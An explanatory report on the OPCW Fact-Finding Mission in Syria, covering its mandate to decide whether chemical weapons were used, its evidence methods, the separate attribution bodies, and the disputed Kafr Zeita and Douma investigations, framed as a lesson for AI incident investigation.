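# The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission in Syria and the case for separating fact-finding from attribution in AI incident investigation

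## What was the Fact-Finding Mission asked to decide?

The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission in Syria is an international team that determines whether anyone has used toxic chemicals as weapons there. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set it up in April 2014, during the Syrian civil war, and it is still working. Its mandate does not include attribution, which is a factual conclusion about which person, group or government carried out an attack. Other bodies took on that question later. Governments face a similar choice over AI incidents, events in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm or nearly does. They can ask one body what happened and another who was responsible, or ask the same investigators both questions.

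### The Convention and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The OPCW oversees how the treaty's 193 member states carry it out. All of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties. A smaller Executive Council meets more often, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, and the treaty took effect for it a month later, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). It joined to avert airstrikes that other states had threatened after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, the Associated Press (2026) reported. UN Security Council resolution 2118 then required Syria to give up its chemical arsenal under international supervision. Other countries have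 since destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, but the OPCW still does not accept Syria's original declaration as accurate and complete.

Chlorine fell largely outside that effort. The treaty lets countries hold it because industry uses it widely, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it, or keeps it, to do harm. Eliminating the declared stockpiles therefore could not settle the allegations of chlorine attacks that followed in 2014, and someone had to investigate each incident.

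### The 2013 precedent

The UN had already set up a similar mission. On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate a rocket attack at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on armed opposition groups. Ban set up a mission the next day, and France and Britain asked it to look at other incidents too. The final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), traces the mission's authority to a General Assembly resolution that the Security Council endorsed in 1988. Åke Sellström, a Swedish professor, led the team, which included experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization.

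Talks over access lasted until mid-August. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, three days before the attack on the Ghouta area outside the city, and investigated that attack during daily five-hour ceasefires. Governments reported 16 incidents. Sellström's team found enough credible information to investigate seven, and concluded that chemical weapons were used in five.

It did not say who had used them. Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, described the task as "whether, not who" at the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Press conference on UN mission to investigate alleged chemical weapons use* (2013). When the Ghouta findings came out in September, Britain, France and the United States all immediately said the findings left "no doubt" that Bashar al-Assad's government was responsible, RFE/RL reported. The limited mandate kept the investigators out of the argument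 about blame, but left it to governments with a stake in the war.

### Creation and mandate

Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, announced the Mission at an Executive Council meeting on 29 April 2014. According to the announcement (OPCW, 2014), Syria had agreed to accept the Mission, and the delegations that spoke gave it their full support. The Council did not vote to create it. The Mission's first report, circulated that June (OPCW, 2014), gives its legal basis as the Director-General's general authority to uphold the object and purpose of the Convention. The report cites Resolution 2118, earlier Council decisions, the Council's general endorsement and Syria's acceptance as additional grounds. Syria gave its acceptance in an exchange of letters in early May and agreed to terms of reference covering legal guarantees, security in government-held areas and the team's activities.

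The mission's stated task was "to establish facts surrounding allegations of use of chlorine". In its February 2015 decision on the first three reports, the OPCW Executive Council noted that this task "does not include the question of attributing responsibility for the alleged use" (OPCW, 2015). Read literally, the original wording could have included the attacker's identity. The Council also backed the continuation of the mission's work. The OPCW recorded forty votes in favour, and the Security Council added its support in March, according to UN News' *Security Council condemns use of chemical weapons in Syria* (2015).

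The Mission's unusual origin drew comment from a state that had supported setting it up. The Russian Federation (2015) told the Council that January that members should discuss the procedures used to define the Mission's mandate.

### How an investigation works

The Mission first tried to follow up an allegation on the ground in May 2014. The team was preparing to visit Harasta, near Damascus, when it heard of a new attack on the town of Kafr Zeyta. It decided to go there instead because it was more likely to find fresh evidence. It contacted two doctors who had treated patients and who agreed to hand over clinical records and blood samples, and it watched video of what were said to be munition remnants.

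The Mission's main difficulty was access. All the alleged attacks had happened in areas outside government control, so the Mission needed safe passage from the government and then from several armed groups. Both sides promised in writing to hold their fire on 27 May. That morning a roadside bomb wrecked the convoy's leading vehicle. Gunmen shot at another and detained some of the team, until the opposition group that had arranged the visit stepped in. Everyone got out, with one minor injury, and the visit ended. The Mission said the denial of access kept it from presenting definitive conclusions. Security conditions still limit what the investigators can do, and led the OPCW to postpone every interview and field visit planned from late February through April 2026.

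Whether or not they reach the site, investigators interview casualties, first responders, treating doctors and other witnesses. For Kafr Zeyta, the team had prepared a separate interview package for each group. Investigators compare the accounts with admission records, clinical histories and autopsy findings, and examine munitions or fragments when it is safe. Chlorine does not persist in the environment, so its use is hard to prove. This is why the first team took such risks to reach a recent site.

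In the same January statement, Russia complained that the early reports relied too heavily on subjective witness accounts and too little on physical evidence, and that there were no proper criteria for choosing witnesses. The ambush partly explains the shortage of physical evidence, since a team that cannot reach a site cannot take its own samples there, but it does not address the complaint about how witnesses were chosen.

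A sample is weak evidence without a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held it. Members of the 2013 UN team, which used OPCW experts and laboratories, witnessed and recorded the taking of each sample, sealed it and travelled with it. At a preparatory laboratory they checked the seals, had the sample divided and resealed the portions. They recorded every handover with a receipt. The team applied the same standard to evidence from governments. Russia submitted a report of sarin in samples from Khan Al Asal, and France submitted one for the town of Saraqueb. The team studied both reports but relied on neither, because it could not verify who had held the samples. Security conditions kept the team from visiting Khan Al Asal. It drew blood from two survivors of the incident there so that DNA could authenticate older samples it expected from the Syrian government, but the government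 could not find those samples.

The Mission also splits its samples. According to the OPCW, the portions go to different designated laboratories in a worldwide network, each working independently, so that a mistake or bias at one need not decide the result.

### Possible conclusions and the standard of proof

The Mission may conclude that a toxic chemical was used as a weapon, or that it was likely used, and both count as findings of use. It may also be unable to determine what happened, or it may find no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone used a chemical weapon. It reached that last conclusion about an October 2017 incident in Al-Yarmouk, which the Syrian government had reported. By spring 2024, the OPCW counted 74 alleged instances in the Mission's reports and a finding of use in 20 of them. The other 54 allegations were not necessarily false, because the Mission may have had too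 little information to reach a finding of use.

When states later set up bodies to identify perpetrators, they limited the work to incidents for which the Mission had reached a conclusion of "used" or "likely used".

How sure must the investigators be? The wording has moved about:

| Date | Investigation | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | UN mission, on Ghouta | "clear and convincing evidence" |
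| June 2014 | The Mission's first report | information "lends credence to the view" |
| September 2014 | The Mission's second report | "a high degree of confidence" |
| March 2019 | The Mission's report on Douma | "reasonable grounds" |

Some of the changes in wording follow changes in the evidence. The June 2014 phrase came from a team that had just lost its only site visit. By September, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council Discusses Findings of Fact-Finding Mission* (2014), the Mission was confident that chlorine had been used as a weapon in three villages. But the phrases do not form a scale. Nobody attached probabilities to them, and although "a high degree of confidence" sounds stronger than "reasonable grounds", there is no rule for how much stronger it is. "Reasonable grounds", the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies, requires a sufficient and reliable body of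 information, but less than a criminal court would require to convict.

### Three questions

The Fact-Finding Mission determines whether someone used a chemical weapon. Arguments about Syria often confuse this with the questions of who used it and who is legally responsible. From 2015 to 2017, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had the task of identifying who used the weapons. That task then passed to the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (the Identification Team), which states authorised in 2018.

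The Identification Team regards the second question, like the first, as fact-finding. "The mandate of the IIT [the Team] is to establish the facts," it wrote in its fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January. Üzümcü had used almost the same phrase when he launched the Mission. In the report, which concerns a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita (also spelled Kafr Zeyta) in October 2016, the Team names the air force whose helicopter dropped the cylinder, the base it flew from and the unit in control. It treats all of this as fact, established on reasonable grounds.

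The Team goes further than the Mission, but it makes only factual findings, which connect a person or an entity with an act. It calls legal findings "intrinsically different" because they concern whether the act was wrongful under the applicable law and what liability follows. The OPCW's governing bodies decide whether a state has broken the Convention, and courts decide whether an individual has committed a crime, with help from a separate UN mechanism that preserves evidence for prosecutors.

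The Syrian arrangement therefore has two boundaries. The first separates the Mission's task from the identification of perpetrators. Both tasks concern facts, and where to divide them was a choice. Only the second boundary separates facts from law. The first has become less visible inside the OPCW, since a single Office of Special Missions has coordinated both tasks since June 2025, as the OPCW (2026) told its members in March.

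### Why stop at the first question?

Most of the recorded reasons for leaving out attribution concern the 2013 UN mission. On 31 August 2013, at the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2013), a reporter pressed the spokesperson, Martin Nesirky, on why Ban did not expand the mandate to cover the culprit. Nesirky answered that the mandate was difficult to change because it came from the General Assembly and the Security Council. That December, Sellström and colleagues said that attribution would take more effort and resources. "We are not free as the police force would be," Sellström said.

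Nesirky also stressed that the mission could establish the facts in an impartial and credible manner. He did not argue that naming a culprit would have stopped the mission from being impartial.

The record for the 2014 Mission is thinner, and two further explanations are inferences. The first is Syria's consent. Assad's government accepted a team that would ask whether chlorine had been used, but it might well have refused one that could name its own air force. According to the OPCW, Syria accepted the Identification Team's mandate for the first time only after Assad fell, which fits this explanation. The second is agreement among the states on the Executive Council. The United States and Russia jointly drafted the February 2015 decision, and the American ambassador, Milulak (2015), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Robert P. Milulak* that they had taken care to avoid aspects that had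 been contentious the year before. He did not list them, but blame was very probably among them.

By the summer of 2015 neither the United States nor Russia was defending the rule that the Mission could not say who had used chemical weapons. In the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2015), the record of a debate on 7 August, Samantha Power of the United States compared the rule to asking a team whether rapes or executions had occurred without asking who was involved, and said it had fed a sense of impunity. The French delegate pointed out that the OPCW's investigators had recorded helicopters at the attacks, and that only one party to the war had any. Vitaly Churkin of Russia did not blame that party, but he too spoke of a gap, which he said politicised statements and propaganda had been filling. All fifteen members voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235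 (2015)*, which left the Mission's mandate unchanged and gave a new body the task of identifying who was responsible.

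## What did the Mission find, and what happened when others were asked who was responsible?

By spring 2024 the Fact-Finding Mission had issued 21 reports. It found that chemical weapons had been used in 20 cases. Fourteen involved chlorine, three involved the nerve agent sarin, and three involved mustard agent, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. The OPCW does not seem to have published a newer total.

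The type of chemical is a clue to who carried out an attack, although the Mission could not follow it up. Chlorine is easy to get, whereas making sarin takes trained chemists and specialised equipment.

### Four cases

After a roadside bomb ended its only site visit in 2014, the Mission investigated that year's chlorine attacks mainly by interviewing people. It interviewed 37 people about Talmenes, Al Tamanah and Kafr Zeita, the three villages where it concluded that chlorine had been used. Of the 37, 32 had seen or heard helicopters as the bombs fell, and 29 had smelled chlorine. The team estimated that the attacks had exposed 350 to 500 people and killed 13. It had taken no samples at the sites, but accounts from the different villages agreed with one another and with the medical records and video.

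The Mission could not confirm the Syrian government's allegation that its soldiers had inhaled a toxic chemical in Jobar, a Damascus suburb, on 29 August 2014. With the government's cooperation, investigators interviewed soldiers and medical staff in Damascus. They thought some of the soldiers might have been exposed to a short-lived irritant, but could not say with confidence that anyone had used a chemical as a weapon. They had too little physical evidence and documentation from the time to check the accounts against.

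Mustard agent leaves investigators more evidence. It raises blisters hours after contact, and traces remain in survivors' bodies for weeks. After shells hit Marea, a town north of Aleppo, on 21 August 2015, the Mission confirmed that at least two people had been exposed to mustard agent and judged it very likely that the chemical had killed a baby.

The attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017 killed nearly 100 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. The town was too dangerous for the Mission to visit, so its members attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and watched medical staff take samples from survivors there, which gave them a secure chain of custody for that evidence. The Syrian government supplied soil and other samples from the town, which also contained sarin. On 29 June the Mission concluded that someone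 had used sarin, or a substance like it, as a weapon. The United States had already blamed Assad's government and fired missiles at the Shayrat air base within three days of the attack.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In August 2015, the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. It had a three-member leadership panel and drew on both UN and OPCW staff. The panel graded evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and named a party only if the evidence was at least sufficient.

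The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism began with nine incidents and named a culprit in four. According to the OPCW, it attributed chlorine attacks on Talmenes in April 2014, and on Sarmin and Qmenas on the same day in March 2015, to the Syrian government. It attributed the mustard attack on Marea to Islamic State. It could not reach a conclusion in the other five cases, including attacks on Al Tamanah and Kafr Zeita. Investigators could be confident that someone had used chlorine in a village and still lack the evidence to name the attacker.

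Naming the Syrian government did not lead the Security Council to punish it. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on people and organisations linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

The panel reported on Khan Shaykhun on 26 October 2017 and said it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible. The crater was consistent with an aerial bomb, and Syrian aircraft had been nearby. Impurities in the sarin matched the chemistry of a key ingredient from Syria's own stockpile. But hospital records showed that 57 patients were admitted before the attack. The panel said it could not tell whether this was due to poor record-keeping in the chaos or to someone staging the evidence to look like an attack by others. It did not think the discrepancy was serious enough to change its conclusion.

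Russia also objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at Shayrat, the base from which the aircraft had supposedly flown. The panel had decided that a visit to the town would add too little to justify the danger, since people had already disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete. That is a reasonable explanation for not visiting the town, but a less satisfying one for taking no samples at the air base, which investigators did visit.

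On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, Russia had vetoed a renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, arguing that the Security Council should read the report first. The United States replied that an investigation's survival should not depend on whether members liked its conclusions. Russia vetoed two more attempts on 16 and 17 November, and the mandate lapsed. The Mission continued under its own mandate. For the next seven months, the OPCW could again establish that a chemical weapon had been used, but no international body had the task of identifying who had used it.

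### The Identification Team

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties voted 82 to 24 to have the Technical Secretariat identify perpetrators in Syria.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility and that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW no such power. The majority relied on an article that makes the Conference responsible for promoting the treaty's purpose and reviewing compliance with it. They also made a narrower argument, based on the treaty's existing requirement that inspectors investigating alleged use report any information that might help identify the origin of a chemical weapon. The 2018 decision uses very similar language, requiring the Secretariat to report "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons". Still,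 Russia was right that setting up a team to look for culprits was new, because it is a bigger job than reporting a clue found during an inspection.

The new Identification Team started work in June 2019. It may investigate only cases in which the Mission found chemical weapons use and the Joint Investigative Mechanism issued no report. Its first list had nine such cases.

The Team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof, affecting at least 30 people, and that a Syrian jet had dropped a sarin bomb five days later, affecting at least 60 (Al-Bab, 2020).

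Syria and Russia rejected the report. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Russia called it politicised and said the Team had relied on findings by the Mission that broke the rules for collecting and keeping physical evidence. The objection deserves attention whatever Russia's motives were, because a body that builds on another's findings can inherit its mistakes. The Team says it treats the Mission's findings as a starting point, then reviews the laboratory data, conducts its own interviews and brings in experts who have not worked on the incident before.

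Syria refused to let the Team into the country but still faced consequences. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, along with any it still held, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The OPCW reported that Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights as a member, including its vote.

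The Team has issued five reports covering seven incidents. It attributed six of the attacks to Assad's forces, including the one at Douma in April 2018, according to a count by the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). The seventh was another mustard attack on Marea, in September 2015, which the Team blamed on Islamic State. Attributions to Islamic State are evidence against the charge that the outcome was always fixed, though they do not prove that the investigators were impartial. The complaint about mandates has continued since Assad's fall. In June 2026 China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, said that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

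### Kafr Zeita in two stages

A later attack on Kafr Zeita shows how the two stages work. On the evening of 1 October 2016, as government forces tried to stop an opposition advance on the city of Hama, a gas cylinder landed near two ventilation openings of a cave system outside the town. Fighters held the caves, and a hospital stood about 300 metres away. Nobody died, but the OPCW identified at least 62 people with symptoms that fitted chlorine exposure, at least 35 of whom received treatment.

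The Mission acquired a chlorine cylinder in April 2017. On 31 January 2022 it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon. It described the substance that escaped from it as a toxic irritant. The Mission could not say who had sent the cylinder.

The Identification Team took up the case in March 2024. It reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and considered data from 13 samples. Twelve of these were rust, paint and brass that the Team took from the cylinder in October 2024. It used them to test whether someone had staged the attack, either with an empty commercial cylinder or with one left over from an earlier strike.

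To fake the scene with an empty cylinder, someone would have had to reproduce the marks of a chlorine leak. The pattern was hard to imitate:

- Rust at the neck of the cylinder held about seven times as much chloride, which chlorine leaves behind when it reacts, as rust on the body. That fits gas rushing out of the top.
- Paint near the neck had 21 times as much of a chlorinated fatty acid as paint on the body. This compound forms when the paint meets reactive chlorine. Bleach could also produce it, so on its own it was not decisive.
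- Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed a red-brown colour on the broken brass valve. In the laboratory, chlorine gas turned similar brass red-brown within 30 minutes by stripping out its zinc. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid turned it only slightly brown after a day.

The valve's red-brown colour was also evidence against the cylinder having been reused from an earlier attack, because that colour does not last. The Team compared two photographs of a cylinder from a 2018 attack on Saraqib. The brass was red-brown within 12 hours, but corrosion had covered it two weeks after the attack. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its gas recently, and the Team knew of no other reported attack nearby that it could have come from.

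These tests cannot rule out that someone carried a full cylinder into the valley and broke it open there. To rule that out, the Team relied on the damage to the cylinder. A ballistics expert calculated that it had hit rocky ground nose-first at about 120 metres per second, or some 430 kilometres an hour. The Mission had found no traces of explosives on it, and there was no tall building nearby that it could have been dropped from. The expert thought that faking the bulge in the nose would have been exceedingly complex.

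The Team also argued from the design of the munition. This was the first known attack with a chlorine cylinder in a metal cradle with three stabilising fins, a design that Syrian forces went on to use repeatedly. Someone trying to frame the government would presumably have copied a weapon it was already known to use. This argument depends partly on the Team's own attributions of the later attacks.

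The Team also found no evidence that anyone had staged the attack. This is weaker evidence, since investigators never reached the site. But Assad's government had strong reason to hand over any evidence of staging, and it gave the Team nothing concrete. The government argued instead that a chemical attack in an open valley would have been militarily pointless. However, chlorine sinks because it is heavier than air, so it is a plausible weapon against people in caves.

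The cylinder reached the OPCW more than six months after it was discovered. The Mission matched it to photographs from the scene, which is good evidence that it was the same object, but there was no unbroken chain of custody, and later laboratory work could not fix that weakness.

The chemical evidence could not show whose aircraft had dropped the cylinder, so the Team relied on witnesses who had heard a helicopter, warnings from local aircraft spotters, military analysis and evidence about the chain of command. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama had dropped the cylinder while under the control of the Tiger Forces, a pro-government unit. It also reported that Syria's military leadership had delegated the authority to use chlorine to operational commanders. The published version leaves out the officers' names. The Team left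 it to others to determine legal responsibility. In EEAS's *Syria* (2026), published a week after the report, the European Union's diplomatic service condemned the use of chemical weapons as a violation of international law.

### How long it took

| | Kafr Zeita | Khan Shaykhun |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 October 2016 | 4 April 2017 |
| Finding of use | 31 January 2022, after 5 years and 4 months | 29 June 2017, after 12 weeks |
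| Attribution | 21 January 2026, almost 4 years later | 26 October 2017, 17 weeks later |
| Total | 9 years and 3 months | Under 7 months |

The Identification Team could not start on Kafr Zeita until the Mission had finished, and then did not start for another two years. The Team noted that by then some witnesses had trouble remembering details or finding documents. It also repeated much of the Mission's work, with new interviews, new toxicologists and new tests on the same cylinder. Some of that repetition was useful because it identified the gas and answered the claims of staging.

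Two bodies also handled the Khan Shaykhun case, and they took less than seven months in total. Dividing the work adds a step, but that alone cannot explain why the Kafr Zeita case took nine years. Khan Shaykhun was a mass killing that had governments' full attention, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism already existed when the Mission reported. When the Mission acquired the Kafr Zeita cylinder, it had many other allegations to deal with, and the Team that later named the attacker did not yet exist.

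### After Assad

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General went to Damascus with a member of the Identification Team, the first from the Team to enter Syria. President Ahmed al-Sharaa promised the investigators full access. In September 2025 officials gave the Team documents about the Kafr Zeita attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the Team's investigations. Security and logistical problems still kept the Team from visiting Kafr Zeita, and it judged that little evidence would remain there after so many years.

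The OPCW put fact-finding, attribution and checks on Syria's declaration under the Office of Special Missions, giving efficiency as its reason. Fact-finding and attribution can also call for the same evidence. In the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the Director-General reported that staff working on the fact-finding mandate had asked Syria for military logs and flight records. Such records could help establish whether an attack happened, and could also show who carried it out.

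Access has meanwhile revealed how much Assad's government had hidden. Syria had declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the find a "momentous discovery". The find strengthens the case against Assad's government over Ghouta, although a matching type of rocket does not show who fired the rockets at Ghouta. Evidence can still go missing, as seventy-five undeclared cylinders did from a site near Aleppo, where the new authorities opened an investigation.

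The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria's state news agency reported that the country had handed over about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme by mid-October (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*), and that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

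Progress on the old allegations has been slower. Fact-finding work inside Syria resumed in November 2025, and a month later a team collected samples at a site near Aleppo. In March 2026 the OPCW promised a report on 16 more incidents "in due course". The report had apparently not appeared by late November. Three attacks from April 2014 remain on the Identification Team's original list of nine.

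## Why was the Douma report disputed?

In April 2018, Douma, about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus, was the last part of eastern Ghouta that the opposition still held. Talks on its surrender collapsed on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. The next evening, people in the town reported a chemical attack. One yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof terrace of an apartment building, its front end in a hole in the concrete. Another lay on a bed in a second building, in a room with a large hole in the ceiling. Witnesses told the Mission that 43 people had died, most of whom appear in videos and photographs taken in and around the first building. Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled Douma, negotiated its surrender the following morning.

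Early on 14 April, the United States, Britain and France bombed a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs in response to the reported chemical attack in Douma. The Mission did not reach the first building until a week later. The three governments had punished Syria before any independent body had confirmed the attack, which gave them a stake in the Mission's findings.

### The Mission's conclusions

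The Mission reported traces of chlorine in an interim report that July, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*, and issued its final report on 1 March 2019. It did not assign blame, but it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It found no evidence of nerve agents. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was "likely" chlorine gas, and it was "possible" that the two cylinders were the source.

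The report was cautious about the gas because bleach can leave some of the same compounds as chlorine gas. The gas itself soon disappears, so investigators who arrive two weeks later have to look for those compounds. The term "reactive chlorine" covers both the gas and the active ingredient in household bleach. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, later dropped the caution. In a statement published in February 2023, he said the Mission had determined that "highly concentrated chlorine gas" had been used (OPCW, 2023).

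The Mission interviewed 39 people and collected 129 samples, of which laboratories analysed 44. It never examined the dead, because families and officials had buried them before it could enter Douma. It considered exhuming bodies, but Syria set conditions and the Mission dropped the idea because so much time had passed. In written replies to Syria and Russia, the OPCW (2019) said the Mission had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the amount of chemical, since it did not know enough about the building, the air flow or how many people were inside. The Mission hired three experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy to explain the holes in the two roofs. They worked separately, using different methods, and concluded that the cylinders could have made the holes.

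### Were the chlorine compounds ordinary?

Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the Mission's Douma team who had spent more than 16 years at the OPCW, wrote to Arias in March 2019 to object to the final report. One of his objections concerned trichlorophenols, which chlorine can form with materials in a building. In his account of the dispute, Whelan (2026) says that the samples contained no more of them than one would expect in the natural environment, and that the Mission left this out. Russia objected that the two laboratories' results for chlorinated products agreed in only one of 33 environmental samples. The OPCW replied that it treated each laboratory's findings as factual, which does not explain the mismatch.

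The Identification Team gave a fuller answer in its report on Douma, which the OPCW (2023) published that January. Chlorine atoms attach to a phenol molecule one at a time, and three of them make the molecule much less reactive. According to the Team's chemist, bleach can add three atoms, but adding a fourth takes chlorine gas at high concentration. At the first building, the laboratories found this pattern in the concrete:

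| Where the concrete came from | Chlorine atoms on the phenols |
|---|---|
| Room under the cylinder | Three and four |
| Edge of the hole in the roof | Three |
| Across the street | One and two |
| Control sample, 20 metres from the entrance | None at reportable levels |

The laboratories found no pentachlorophenol, which is evidence against an old pesticide as another possible source of the four-chlorine compound. That compound is an impurity that makes up 5 to 10% of some products based on pentachlorophenol, and the Team knew of no natural process that would remove the pentachlorophenol and leave the impurity behind.

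The clean control sample counts against Whelan's explanation, though it is only one sample. Another weakness is that a third party collected the concrete from the room under the cylinder on 8 April, before the Mission arrived, and the Team had to reconstruct who had held it. But at the second building, the Mission itself collected the pillow cover and paint that contained the four-chlorine compound, so the finding of chlorine gas does not depend on that piece of concrete.

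The wood samples are harder to explain without chlorine gas. Conifer wood from a basement in the first building and from the bed in the second contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride. According to the Team, chlorine gas is the only chemical that produces both on its own, and no scientific literature had reported this at the time of the attack. When one laboratory exposed pieces of the samples to more chlorine, trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in some and a hundredfold in others. The smaller increase meant that chlorine had already used up more of the material it could react with. At the first building, wood near the floor had received more chlorine than wood two metres up, as expected of a heavy gas.

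Someone faking this with bleach would have had to treat the wood with bleach and acid separately, rinse it in between, and guess which pieces the inspectors would take. It would have been easier to stage the scene by bringing in a real chlorine cylinder and opening the valve, which Syria suggested had happened at the second building. By April 2019 Russia no longer disputed that chlorine gas may have been present on the cylinders, but it did dispute how the cylinders had got there.

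### Had the cylinders fallen?

Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, thought both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed the chemical attacks, published his leaked assessment. Russia had sent the OPCW strikingly similar arguments 17 days earlier, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), a critical account of the two inspectors and their supporters.

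Russia's main argument was that a cylinder dropped from a Syrian helicopter would have done far more damage to the roof and to itself. It said the helicopters flew over towns at 2,000 metres or more, so a cylinder would have landed at about 200 metres per second. An object reaches roughly that speed after falling 2,000 metres without air resistance. The Mission's experts did not assume an altitude but worked backwards from the damage. They thought the first cylinder had struck the structure above the terrace, which slowed it before it hit the floor.

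The Identification Team's ballistics expert calculated that a cylinder could break through that floor at about 30 metres per second, but had to hit it at 55, with its nose pointing down at 45 degrees, to make a similar hole. Without air resistance, these speeds correspond to falls of about 45 and 155 metres. The Team also commissioned trials with replica cylinders to test whether someone could have thrown the originals from a neighbouring building. The tallest building beside the second site rose 16 metres above the hole in the roof, and a cylinder falling that far would reach only about 18 metres per second.

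Russia also argued that a mortar or artillery shell had made the first hole, pointing to soot and to fragment marks on the walls. A witness told the Mission that someone had lit a fire in the room below after the attack, reportedly to clear the chemical. That fire would explain the soot. The Mission and the Team thought the damage did not fit an explosion at the hole.

At the second building, Russia objected that the hole was far wider than the cylinder and that the bed was not beneath the hole. The OPCW replied that the cylinder, which was 140 centimetres long and had a metal frame, had landed on its side and made a hole of 166 by 105 centimetres. It said the cylinder had then hit the floor and kept enough energy to reach the bed. This last step is the least intuitive part of the OPCW's explanation, but the Team's experts used simulations to calculate that a fall would flatten one side of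 the cylinder and bend the fins on its frame, as the photographs showed.

Two details from the first building are easier to interpret. The paint on the cylinder had a grid of marks that matched a metal mesh on the terrace. A video from soon after the attack shows a white coating on the end of the cylinder, and the coating was gone by the next day. The Team thought it was probably frost, which forms when a liquefied gas escapes quickly.

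The evidence had deteriorated by the time the Team examined it. Photographs show that before the Mission reached the first building, someone had turned the cylinder and removed most of its metal frame. The Team judged that this did not affect its conclusions. The Team never visited Douma, so its almost 80,000 simulated trajectories relied on other people's measurements and photographs. In July 2021, Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders. The reports by the Mission's three experts are not public, so outsiders cannot check them against Henderson's.

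### The toxicologists

Whelan's other complaint was about the deaths. In June 2018 he and two colleagues went to Germany to consult military toxicologists. In *Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe*, Maté (2026) says the toxicologists ruled out chlorine. The victims appeared to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, without trying to escape, and had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. The toxicologists also raised the possibility of staging. Maté writes for The Grayzone and has long championed Whelan's case, but the OPCW itself told a tribunal that the information from toxicologists in Whelan's letters "was not included in the Final Report". According to Maté, the report did not mention the consultation either.

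The Mission's report left out an expert opinion on how the victims died, and member states did not know that the opinion existed. This was a serious omission because the Mission had not examined any of the bodies. The Mission could have reported the opinion and explained why it disagreed.

The Identification Team later consulted a different toxicologist, who concluded that the accounts of victims and medical staff fitted a rapid release of a large dose of chlorine. Two computer models of the gas supported this. In both, escape from the third floor would have become almost impossible within about 20 seconds, and the gas would have reached deadly levels on every floor within three minutes. The Team explained the location of the bodies by the way people in eastern Ghouta had learned to respond to chlorine attacks, which was to climb, because the gas sinks. This time the gas was coming from the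 roof, so people who climbed from the basement went into it.

Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foam visible in the videos. The Team says the toxicologist also reviewed videos and photographs, but the toxicologist's conclusion, as the Team reports it, is about the accounts. The Team attributed the foam to chlorine reacting with moisture in the body. It recorded pinpoint pupils, which doctors usually associate with nerve agents, although laboratory tests found no trace of nerve agents. It accepted that none of the reported symptoms was unique to chlorine and relied on them in combination with the other evidence.

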